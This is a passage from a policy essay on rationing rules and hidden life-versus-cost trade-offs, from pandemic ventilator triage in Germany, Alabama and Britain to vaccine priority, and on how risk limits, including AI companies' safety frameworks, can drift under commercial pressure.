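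Germany put its triage rule into law after its constitutional court told legislators in 2021 to protect disabled people from unequal treatment during a shortage. The 2022 law let doctors consider only a patient's short-term chance of survival, ruled out age, disability and frailty as criteria, and forbade moving a ventilator from one patient to another. Doctors sued, and according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the court struck the law down in 2025 because it restricted doctors' professional freedom and the power to make such rules belonged to the states. The court did not decide whether the criteria themselves were acceptable, and the duty to protect disabled people remains.

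In Alabama and England, critics forced changes within weeks or days, before anyone could show that the rule had led to a patient's death. They could see what the rule sacrificed from its text alone. Conley and Davis (2022), in *Can Bioethics Guide Governance in Public Health Emergencies?*, conclude that American hospitals rarely or never used their rationing plans. They cite news reports that every American Covid patient who needed a ventilator in the spring of 2020 got one, though some later patients couldn't find a bed in intensive care. So the pandemic shows how people react to a published rule, but gives little evidence of whether they would accept one that was deciding who died.

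#### Who got the first vaccines

Vaccines were scarce everywhere at first, so governments had to apply their rules for rationing them. In November 2020, staff advising a federal vaccine committee favored vaccinating essential workers before people over 65, partly because older Americans are disproportionately white. Their modeling suggested that starting with older people would prevent slightly more deaths. After heavy criticism, the committee voted in December to put people aged 75 and over in the same group as frontline workers.

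The states then chose different schemes. Conley and Davis praise West Virginia for starting with the elderly, who were dying in the greatest numbers. They found that the more complex schemes in New York and North Carolina favored people with medical connections, political influence or good internet access. Local politics shaped the rollout far more than ethical theory did. Conley and Davis want elected officials to make such decisions, with experts supplying only medical facts. Alabama's ventilator criteria came from a state health department. Elected officials would be easier to punish for a bad rule, but they might still write one.

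### Should the trade-off stay hidden?

Officials who fear a public reaction have some reason to disguise decisions that trade lives against money. A hospital that tells a family it is withdrawing treatment to save money for other patients hurts the family and weakens a belief most people want to keep, that no life has a price. The legal scholar David Orentlicher defends one form of disguise for this reason in *Matters of Life and Death* (2001). Doctors sometimes call a treatment "futile", as if it could not work, when they mean that it costs too much for what it would achieve. Orentlicher thinks society may have implicitly authorized this deception, much as it authorizes undercover policing.

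Francis answers that undercover policing is different. Everyone benefits from it, courts limit it, and the people it deceives have usually done something wrong. A patient who is told that treatment is futile has none of these protections, and the family can't easily challenge what sounds like a scientific finding. The disguise also stops working once people learn about it, and they may then distrust doctors who are telling the truth.

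Britain's experience in 2020 supports Francis on this point. Withholding the points system spared officials a public fight, but doctors still expected to have to choose between patients. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report* found that clinicians worried about the lack of guidance. A contributor to *Not Thinking About the Worst*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, recalled waiting for the country's chief medical officers to settle questions such as whether to take one patient off a ventilator to give it to another, but no rules came. If hospitals had run out of room, each would have improvised. Newdick, Sheehan and Dunn (2020), in *Tragic choices in intensive care during the COVID-19 pandemic*, argue that rationing must follow a fair and consistent process, which is hard to achieve without a common rule.

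In March 2026 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* recommended that the four UK governments consult the public widely and publish, before an emergency, a framework for rationing intensive care with clear triggers for using it. During a pandemic, officials would review the framework against current patient data and report publicly on any use. Publishing early would give critics time to improve the rules, as they did in Alabama, without the pressure of a surge of patients.

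The historical record may make candour look better than it is, because historians study the hidden arrangements that came to light, usually after failing badly, and nobody can count the ones still working in secret. Vagueness about why a society accepts a risk may also do little harm, and may even help people live with it, as long as they know how large the risk is. American road policy has lasted without anyone defending the total number of deaths, but drivers can look that number up. Haemophilia patients could not find out how dangerous their medicine was, so they couldn't refuse it or organize against it.

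If a company says only that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of catastrophe, the public does not know how much risk remains. Outsiders have no yearly toll from which to estimate it.

### Revision and drift

A limit can change without failing. In an open revision, decision-makers change a limit because they have learned something about the risk, as Britain did in 2021 when it changed its rules on blood from gay and bisexual men. Drift happens when a limit moves because reaching it is inconvenient. This can happen without bad faith, because people under pressure to find an exception will often find a plausible one.

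It can be difficult to tell whether a limit is being loosened because of new evidence or because it is inconvenient. The US proposal to delay the automatic braking requirement, for example, cites new tests but also suits carmakers. An inconvenient limit can also be a bad one, as with saccharin. Congress exempted it by a public vote, and the exemption probably did no harm, because scientists later found that saccharin causes tumors in rats through a mechanism that does not operate in people.

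The timing of reviews helps show whether a company is revising its risk limit fairly. A company that reconsiders the limit only when a finished product is about to cross it has a strong reason to notice arguments for loosening and overlook arguments for tightening. Suppose a limit is reviewed ten times, and each time the new evidence is equally likely to support doubling the permitted risk or halving it. Reviewers who follow the evidence in both directions will typically make five increases and five reductions, which leaves the limit where it started. Reviewers who act only on the evidence for doubling will make about five increases and end up permitting about 32 times the original risk, even though real evidence supported each increase.

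AI companies have changed or clarified their rules just as a new model was about to test them, as Anthropic did with its security standard and OpenAI did with its Critical level. Both changes may have been right, but no outside body had the power to reject them.

Several features of AI make drift more likely:

- **Rapid releases.** If a company releases a model every four months and a harm takes two years to appear, six more models will be out before anyone learns that the first limit was too loose. HIV spread through the blood supply in a similar way, because infected people stayed well for years.
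- **Rivalry.** A company that loosens its limit gives competitors a reason to do the same. A company that tightens its limit may lose customers, so competitors have less reason to follow.
- **Few visible victims before a disaster.** Disability groups could speak for the people whom Alabama's rule threatened. The future victims of an engineered pandemic don't know who they are, and no existing right clearly lets them challenge a release.
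- **No recovery from the worst outcomes.** Blood services became safer after thousands of infections, and Japan tightened its nuclear goals after Fukushima. Human extinction, or a permanent loss of control over AI, would leave nobody able to correct the limit.

Smaller incidents could provide some of the missing pressure. Hacking by AI agents already has identifiable victims, and the breach of the Australian health portal led that government to plan stricter rules. Companies also publish their frameworks, so outsiders can see what changed between versions. Both checks are weaker for a biological attack, because the first visible failure could be the catastrophe itself.
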